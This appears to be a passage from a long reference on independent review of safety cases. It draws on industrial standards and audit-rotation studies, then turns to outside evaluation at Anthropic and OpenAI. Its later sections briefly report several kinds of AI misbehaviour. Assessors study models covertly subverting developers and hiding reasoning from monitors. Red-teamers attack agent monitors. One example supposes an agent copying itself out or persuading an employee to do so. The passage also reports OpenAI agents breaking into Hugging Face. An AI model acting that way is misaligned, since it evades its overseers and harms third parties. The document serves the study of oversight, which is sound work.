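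| UK independent safety assessment | An outside expert or team | As agreed in the assessor's plan | A new version of the safety case | The assessor's report |
| 29 CFR 1910.119 (US plants with highly hazardous chemicals) | A team with at least one employee who knows the process and one member who knows the method | Every five years | Nothing, though each change needs its own safety check | An updated hazard analysis |
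| UK offshore safety case regulations (2015) | The operator or owner of the installation | At least every five years | An order from the regulator | A summary, which goes to the regulator within 28 days |
| IAEA guide SSG-25 (nuclear power plants) | The plant's operator, then the national regulator | About every ten years | Major events lead to separate special reviews | A report with an overall judgement and planned improvements |

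None of these rules requires an organisation to replace the previous reviewer, and some allow authors to review their own work. Under the American rule, the team that wrote a plant's hazard analysis can revalidate it five years later. The employer must separately certify every three years that it has checked its compliance with the rule, but this certification covers the company's procedures and practices, not the hazard analysis itself. British offshore operators also review their own safety cases. An independent verifier checks the equipment that prevents major accidents, and the regulator must accept any material change to the safety case, but a review that leads to no material change ends with a summary.

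### How far the reviewer must be from the author

IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that people seldom need, a SIL 1 function must fail on fewer than one in ten of the occasions when it is needed, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than one in 10,000. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by a company that sells such systems and assesses them, sets out how independent the assessor must be at each level:

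- At SIL 1, an independent person is enough.
- At SIL 2, an independent person may do it, but an independent department is preferable.
- At SIL 3, an independent department may do it, but an independent organisation is preferable.
- At SIL 4, only an independent organisation will do.

The preferable option is more appropriate when the design is new or complex, or when the company has little experience of similar ones. The SIL comes from the hazard analysis, so the standard uses a parallel scale for that analysis and the other earliest documents, based on how many people an accident could hurt or kill.

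An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* quotes a note in the standard that lets a company use its own safety experts, provided that their management and resources are separate from the developers'. But a small firm may have to hire an outsider even where the standard requires only an independent person, because all its qualified staff have worked on the design.

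These levels come from the 2010 edition, which is still current. IEC (2026) lists a third edition with new requirements on levels of independence in an annex, and gives 13 November 2026 as the date voting closed. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gave early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, classes risks from A, the lowest, to D. The trade website 42how describes the standard's four levels of reviewer independence. At I0 a review is advisable but not compulsory, and the author must not do it. At I1 the review is compulsory. At I2 the reviewer must come from another team and have a different direct superior. At I3 the reviewer must come from another department or organisation that is independent of the authors in management, resources and authority to release the product. The final safety assessment requires I2 for class C and I3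 for class D.

The analysis of hazards and risks needs an I3 review whatever the class. This seems sensible, because the analysis determines the class. If authors could choose a less independent reviewer for a low-risk system, an analysis that underestimated the risk would also receive a weaker review. The 2018 edition remains current, though ISO's catalogue page for one part of the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), shows a new draft.

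Moving from I1 to I3 changes who the reviewer reports to, but not necessarily what she knows. IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation, treats technical independence as separate from managerial and financial independence. Easterbrook described in 1996 how NASA applied all three. Outside analysts decided for themselves what to examine, had a separate budget so that nobody could cut it to influence them, and tried to use different methods from the developers. NASA adopted this arrangement for its crewed missions after an inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger criticised the lack of independent oversight. For the shuttle's software it cost about $3.2 million a year, when a single mission cost around $700 million.

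NASA's current software rules (NPR 7150.2D, 2022) require independent analysis for its most important projects and for others that senior managers select. Independence costs money and also limits what analysts learn. Easterbrook writes that they inevitably have less access to the development team than they would like.

### Intervals and triggers

Nobody seems to have derived the five-year and ten-year intervals from data on how fast assumptions go out of date. Britain's offshore rules once required operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years. In 2005 the government replaced this with a review every five years, and a safety case now stays valid for the life of the installation unless something material changes.

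SSG-25, the nuclear guide, gives reasons for its ten-year review interval. It lists what is likely to change in that time, including safety standards, scientific knowledge, the plant's surroundings, the effects of ageing and the experience of the staff. Small modifications may also add up to a danger that none of them posed separately. The operator assesses 14 topics, from the condition of equipment to safety culture, and then considers them together. Reviewing only after large modifications would miss most of these changes.

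IEC 61511 also requires an assessment during operation, partly to check whether people run and maintain the system as its designers assumed. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text by Lundteigen, includes a sample specification for a gas detector that states such assumptions. Leaks should occur less than once a year, and the detector should miss fewer than one in 100 of them, so undetected leaks should happen less than once in 100 years.

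Suppose the plant logs eight leaks in five years. That is 1.6 a year, so if the detector is only just good enough, the plant can expect an undetected leak about once in 63 years. The rate is also above the standard's "low-demand" limit of one demand a year, so engineers can no longer use the same measure of reliability. Nobody changed the detector or its specification, so a rule that required review only after modifications would not have triggered one.

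Reviews before start-up are still important. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a British guide, reports that specification errors caused almost half of serious control-system incidents. The figure comes from *Out of Control*, a study of 34 incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which attributed about another fifth to changes after commissioning. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation with money for only one thorough review should usually hold it before start-up.

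According to Lundteigen, of the assessments before start-up, IEC 61511 requires only the last, when the system is already in place. Many operators do only that one. The 61508 Association considers this a false economy, because an early assessment takes the same amount of work and can reveal mistakes before anyone has built on them.

### One assessor's work

An engineer who assesses a gas plant's safety requirements specification, and the safety case that relies on it, is doing what the standards call a functional safety assessment. She has to judge whether the specification is complete, consistent and sufficient. The standards use "validation" more narrowly than this reference does, to mean showing that the installed system meets the specification.

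An independent safety assessor first decides how closely to examine the safety case. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for assessors in Britain, tells her to consider how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. She must not rely on the level of risk stated in the safety case. If it wrongly concludes that an explosion is almost impossible, and she therefore reviews it only lightly, she will probably miss the error.

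The guidance says that authors may make mistakes from unfamiliarity if they have little experience of similar systems, and from complacency if they have a lot. It gives no formula for weighing these two risks. Heavy reuse of older components is another warning sign, because people may not fully understand how those components behave, as happened with Ariane 5's software.

The 61508 Association says everyone involved should approve the review plan before work starts. This avoids later arguments about access, but it also gives the project team a say in what the reviewer examines. NASA's analysts decided for themselves what to examine.

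**The sample.** She won't read everything. Lundteigen describes spot checks of the main documents, with a few days' preparation by one or two people and a visit of one or two days. Suppose the specification covers 40 safety functions, three of which contain a serious error, and she examines ten at random. Even if she never overlooks an error in a function she examines, the chance that her sample includes none of the three is

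(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.41

She therefore has a 59 percent chance of finding at least one, and will find an average of 0.75 of the three. She could start with the functions whose failure would do the most harm, but then she relies on the authors' judgement of harm, which may be wrong. Checking a mixture of the most dangerous functions and a few random ones seems safer. The ISA Working Group recommends that the plan allow her to investigate further if the early findings are bad, and it doesn't accept a thin safety case as a reason to review less thoroughly.

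At an entry meeting, the assessor goes through her checklist with the project team, and one member then collects documents that might answer each item. This saves her time, but it lets the people under review select the evidence, so she should also request some documents herself. The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed at all. It wants the person in charge of an assessment to be able to think beyond the checklist.

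Its list of common gaps in specifications is a good place to start:

- how often the plant will really need each safety function
- how fast the function must respond
- what counts as success, such as how much a closed valve may leak
- what should happen when part of the function fails

In Lundteigen's sample, the gas detector must respond within five seconds, and its alarm must reach the operator's screen within another two. The assessor can check these figures against the equipment in an afternoon. But she also has to ask how long a leak would take to reach something that could ignite it, which depends on the wind and the layout of the plant. For valves, the Association suggests asking whether anyone can measure the leakage with the equipment in place, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the plant meets the leakage requirement.

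The assessor lists what she doesn't understand and discusses it with the team. Some of her points will turn out to be misunderstandings. The Working Group lets the client comment on her draft report, but not veto it or demand changes. The 61508 Association advises an assessor who meets a defensive reaction to take a "less critical, and more understanding and helpful approach". That may get her more information, but the team could also learn that taking offence leads to a gentler assessment.

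Easterbrook follows one finding through NASA's process. An analyst enters a report of an inconsistency into a database, a developer marks it as corrected, and three months later the analyst checks the new draft and signs to close the report. Only the person who raised the problem can declare it solved. Even so, the correction may introduce a new error, or somebody may undo it in a later draft. Analysts settle many minor points by telephone, which is quicker but leaves no record for whoever reviews the document next.

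If the developers reject a finding, the analyst can take it to his manager, then to the customer's board that approves changes, and eventually to a safety panel outside NASA. Each level can take months. He also has to explain a technical risk to senior managers who may know little about software, while the developers only have to tell them what the correction will cost.

The independent assessor's report recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection of the safety case, and names who must deal with each finding. Her opinion applies only to the final version, even if she has commented on every draft. The next assessor must confirm that the plant has resolved her recommendations, which gives the reviews some continuity even when the people change.

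An assessor is usually paid by the project that needs their approval. Froome notes that this can make the assessor reluctant to pursue a problem, and can make the project reluctant to dismiss a poor assessor for fear of appearing to silence them. He suggests judging assessors by how much of the safety argument they have covered. This would have exposed the adviser who signed off the Nimrod work without reading it.

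An assessor may also have to decide how much weight to give someone else's approval. *Independently Assessing Legacy Safety Systems* (Furse, Vickers and Edwards, 2007) lists this among the difficulties with older systems that a project reuses. The suppliers may come from several countries and have their own assessors, and the main evidence may be that the system has worked so far.

### Replacing the reviewer in company audits

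None of the safety rules above requires an organisation to change reviewers, so we can't use them to test whether a new person finds more. The closest test comes from finance, where an outside accounting firm, led by one of its partners, audits a listed company's accounts every year. Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner on an American audit and the second partner who reviews it have had to hand over after five years and stay away from that client for another five. The firm can remain, along with its files and most of the team.

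Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China using unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect if a new reviewer helps, but also in the departing partner's last year.

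The increase in the last year cannot come from a fresh perspective, since the partner had been reviewing the same company for years. He presumably worked harder, or gave way less, because he knew a successor would soon review his files. If the same holds in engineering, an organisation could improve this year's review by announcing that someone else will do the next one.

*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) identified changes of audit partner from companies' correspondence with the financial regulator. After a change, companies were no more or less likely to misstate their accounts, but they discovered and announced more errors in accounts they had already published. They also set aside more against tax benefits they might never receive, which suggests that new partners questioned optimistic estimates. The previous partner had signed accounts that already contained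 the older errors, so these errors are evidence for using a different reviewer rather than for repeating the review.

Other studies found no benefit from changing audit partners, or even found harm. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the American audit regulator's data on many listed companies. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found lower-quality accounts in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two.

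The studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Adjustments are corrections made by an auditor, so they are fairly direct evidence of detection, although more of them could also mean that the draft accounts were worse. The study by Gipper and colleagues covers far more American companies than the one by Laurion and colleagues, whose sample depends on which companies exchanged letters with the regulator. Together, the results suggest that a new partner sometimes finds old errors, but that the average benefit is too small to show up in a large sample.

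Changing the whole audit firm seems riskier. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client. They found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship. New auditors may miss fraud because they don't know the company yet. But companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors, so the change itself may not explain the higher rate of fraud.

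Several features of auditing don't carry over to safety. Accounts follow common rules, so a partner who has audited one retailer already knows much of what she needs to audit the next, while a new reviewer of a reactor or an aircraft may need years to understand it. Auditors mostly check accounts against those rules, which is closer to verification than to judging whether a specification is right. Some companies also misstate their accounts on purpose, so a reviewer's friendship with the client is more dangerous in auditing than in a field where most errors are honest. Problems missed while a new reviewer is still learning are also harder to put right in safety, because a company can correct last year's accounts but a plant can't undo an explosion.

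### A fresh look against lost knowledge

The drug-library example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects might balance. A first review by the pharmacist's colleague left 34 percent of the assumptions hidden. The table shows what could remain hidden after a second review of the unchanged document. Two of the possible second reviewers are new and don't know the system, so they find only half of what they normally would.

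| Second reviewer | Assumptions still hidden |
|---|---|
| The same colleague, who remembers approving the text and finds nothing new | 34% |
| The same colleague, who reads it as if for the first time | 26% |
| A new pharmacist with the same background, who finds half as much as usual | 30% |
| A nurse with the opposite pattern, who finds half as much as usual | 21% |

Replacing the colleague with a similar pharmacist may or may not help, depending on how freshly the colleague would have read the text. The nurse does better than either, even at half her usual effectiveness. The colleague's best performance would beat hers only if she lost more than about two-thirds of that effectiveness. So whether a new reviewer thinks differently may matter more than whether she is new. This could also help explain the weak results in auditing, where the new partner comes from the same firm and has the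 same training and methods.

The example leaves out changes to the system. A returning reviewer has an advantage in judging these because she remembers what used to be true and why the authors rejected the alternatives. Easterbrook points out that a NASA analyst's own model of a specification takes a lot of work to keep up to date. If the analyst leaves and nobody else understands the model, his successor has to start again. Gipper and colleagues found a similar pattern in auditing, where hours were highest at the start of a partner's term and fell over time, which suggests that new partners need extra time to learn about the client.

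An organisation can reduce how much knowledge it loses when reviewers change by staggering the changes, so that somebody from the last review takes part in the next. American audits have two partners who must rotate, and a firm can replace them in different years. In safety work, new reviewers should probably read the specification and write down their own questions before talking to their predecessors, who may pass on their blind spots along with their knowledge.

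Another remedy is a mixed team, which could combine requirements from two of the rules in the table. The American chemical rule requires somebody who knows the process, and IEC 61511 requires somebody who has not worked on the project. A team with both would have an outsider to ask questions and an insider to answer them. Froome also prefers teams for most projects, because their members can check each other's work and cover specialities such as human factors. However, the insider should not make the final decision, because the outsider's concerns may then be dropped after the meeting.

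American chemical plants must keep every hazard analysis and update for the life of the process, so a new team can see what earlier teams considered. A record of the questions the last reviewer asked and the answers she accepted would be even more useful, because the next reviewer could then focus on different questions.

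## How AI developers organise outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that describes which abilities would make an AI model dangerous and what precautions each would call for. It also specifies when someone outside the company must review a risk report. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy resembles a safety specification, although most of it governs the company's conduct rather than its models' behaviour.

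### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. An earlier version required the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The last round before the change had also been three days late, according to the company's list of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

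External review of a risk report is compulsory only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits so much that readers could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's chief executive, its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the employee in charge of the policy can each declare a report significantly redacted. But the first condition for outside review is whether the company's models have crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic already disagree about this, and under the policy Anthropic decides whether it needs a reviewer. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by always requiring the most independent kind of review for hazard analyses.

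Anthropic has gone further than its rule requires. METR reviewed parts of its February and August 2026 risk reports, although Anthropic did not think the models they covered had crossed the threshold.

Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to request an external review of a whole report or a section. People outside the management can therefore order a review even if the company considers the threshold far away, though the review may be private. The same update gave the Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and a right to regular briefings.

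Between risk reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. External review is compulsory only for the risk reports, so the new model could be in public use for months before an outsider has to examine the argument for its safety.

### Who reviews, what they see and when

The policy requires reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and to know how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, so their revenue and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have a relative, partner or housemate who works at Anthropic. The policy doesn't limit how many reports the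 same organisation may review.

Reviewers receive the full report, except for anything Anthropic must legally withhold. Version 3.4 clarifies that Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This is reasonable, because few people are expert in both biological weapons and the monitoring of AI agents. But reviewers who see only some sections could miss a mismatch between two of them, like the mismatch in units on the Mars Climate Orbiter.

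The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where she disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. She also judges whether the redactions are justified and whether they hide anything relevant to her disagreements. METR (2026) had already assessed redactions this way in its March review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report. The reviewer can publish anything she likes except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated her.

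Anthropic's executives have normally made their decision by the time a required review starts. Staff draft the report, and the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy approve it. It then goes to the board and the Trust, and to the external reviewers within a week of that. Anthropic says it will try to finish external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. It also expects to seek comments before the executives decide from trusted outsiders, who need not meet the criteria for external reviewers.

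Anthropic asks reviewers to publish within 30 days, but METR's review of the February report took nine weeks. If the next report came out three months after the last one, Anthropic would have about four weeks to act on a review that took that long.

### Who reviews the policy

None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to review the policy itself. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer need not consider whether the procedures are any good. Haddon-Cave criticised audits of military safety cases for the same limitation.

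The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, which leaves the public to rely on trust. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It publishes each version by the day it takes effect and lists what has changed, so it cannot quietly drop a commitment, but readers cannot learn from the list whether an expert thought the changes wise.

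The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might increase it much less, because doubling research input doesn't necessarily double output.

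In this case, publishing the policy was a form of outside review that took little effort. Readers noticed an ambiguity in the text, but they might have found it harder to spot a threat that the policy left out.

Version 3.4 changed the threshold again. Anthropic now says it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress kept the same pace or slowed. It reasons that the existing trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. This may be right, but the threshold also helps determine when external review is required, and Anthropic could change it without an outside reviewer's agreement.

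### Three tiers of access at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the system the company announced on 15 October.

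| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

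Anthropic has given up any veto over what the six researchers conclude about its risks, incidents and practices, though it could have vetoed publication of at least some of METR's earlier reviews. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

This makes the review more independent, because a company with a veto can suppress a bad review without anyone knowing it existed. But it doesn't ensure that the public can check what METR writes, as the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment showed. Excluding model architecture may also matter, because METR's earlier reviews relied partly on people being able to read a model's reasoning, and a change in architecture could affect how much of that reasoning is readable text.

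Anthropic can still veto publication in the first tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's policy promises external reviewers more freedom than this, so the review would probably not count as a full external review under that policy. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

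Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

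### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers often allow this so that attackers can't exploit a weakness. However, the worst findings may be out of date by the time readers see the report, as happened with METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report.

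OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Some statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
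| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims depend partly on the last. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that it never attempted any.

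Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. "Attestation" here means that the company under review vouches for a fact, which is almost the opposite of re-attestation, where an outsider vouches for the company's document.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run penalised a model for writing down bad intentions. Apollo can publish this if the training records confirm it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's signature. If OpenAI refuses to sign, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

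There is a reasonable case for the rule, since employees can be wrong and a company may look more carefully before it signs something. A formal procedure might, for example, have led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure sooner. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that are not recorded anywhere, and hidden assumptions, like the one at Vidant, are often unrecorded.

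Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot programme much more restrictive than the access he had described. The assessors cannot see employees' Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak with and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. But thezvi, who welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible partners, also finds the access "nothing like employee level".

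OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it developed the rules with input from the assessors to balance access against security and confidentiality. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

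### Testing a model and reviewing a document

Much of these evaluators' work is testing. A tester runs a model or a safeguard and reports what happens, while a reviewer judges whether a document's assumptions, reasoning and requirements are sound. OpenAI's description of how it uses outsiders similarly separates model evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject experts. Its later guide for evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), is about testing models and their safeguards.

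METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes both tests of developers' systems and reviews of their methods. In March 2026, a METR employee reported on three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. In its 2025 work on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, METR reviewed methods and recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments.

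Tests based on a safety policy, like those based on the drug library, can't reveal what their source leaves out. If a policy requires monitors to catch any agent that copies itself to an outside computer, a tester can try to get a copy past them, but somebody still has to ask whether the policy should also cover an agent that persuades an employee to make the copy.

Transluce comes closest to asking such questions at OpenAI, since it will examine both the quality of the company's tests and what they leave out. But none of the four agreements, as OpenAI describes them, includes a review of whether the company has made the right safety commitments. Thezvi complains that they also include no check on whether OpenAI keeps its existing commitments.

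Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in a pilot of a broader kind of outside assessment, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the four companies would operate outside their control. It reached its own view of that risk rather than setting out to review a document by each company. METR says the published version omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

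Both companies also signed the White House accord. Neither seems to have published rules as detailed as Anthropic's on who must review its risk documents and when. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming worked almost entirely from the published paper.

### Who pays the evaluators

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will provide embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but says the money should come from governments or a common pool in the long term.

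On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The letter says that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

Accenture may not meet the condition on other business. The newsletter Newsroom Test lists it among the large consulting firms in Anthropic's partner network, which helps businesses adopt Claude. Channel Dive reports that Anthropic rewards partners in this network for winning customers jointly and gives them credits for referring new business. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious danger in Claude, they might therefore make it harder for other parts of the firm to sell it.

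In Accenture's favour, it is far too large to depend on one AI company, and its other clients would have reason to be angry if it missed a danger in a product they use. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Anthropic also argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which METR may know less well. As the section on shared blind spots suggests, an evaluator with different experience could be worth having despite its commercial ties to the developer, provided that another evaluator has none.

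METR avoids most of these ties. It says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of publications. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

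Similar doubts apply to Goodfire's work for OpenAI. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the work looks much like ordinary contracting. Goodfire's findings may still be correct, and the refusal counts somewhat in its favour, but its public reports will probably carry less weight than METR's.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets access to assess them, so even an evaluator with its own funding has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have this problem.

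### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack.

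According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, one of the three, says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. All three researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext.

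In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter, which included continued work with outside researchers.

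Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and may have legal reasons not to. But the dispute can affect reviews whichever side is right, because reviewers depend on employees who are willing to answer their questions. An OpenAI engineer who is unsure what she is allowed to tell an assessor may now give a short answer, or none. The three dismissed researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

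A written rule listing the subjects employees may discuss with evaluators could reduce the problem for both sides. An engineer who kept to the list would know that she was safe, and the company could show when somebody had gone beyond it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues who work on the same risks is a step towards such a rule.

### Six people and a whole laboratory

Some security professionals doubt that six people can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their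 time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

A small team is more likely to find a problem that shows up in many documents. If the six read a randomly chosen tenth of the relevant documents and recognise a problem whenever they see it, they have a 10 percent chance of finding one that only a single document reveals. If 20 documents reveal it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A team of this size could notice a bad habit that runs through the whole company, but would probably miss an isolated event unless somebody pointed it out, which makes it even more important that employees feel free to speak.

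The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too much to read in the time available. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

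METR's six researchers at Anthropic will have much longer than six days, but they may still need AI models to search the records. If they use Claude, they will rely on a model from the family under review. A model from another company would be safer in this respect, but it may share some of Claude's errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found. The researchers could check the search by reading a random sample of the records themselves and counting what the AI models missed.
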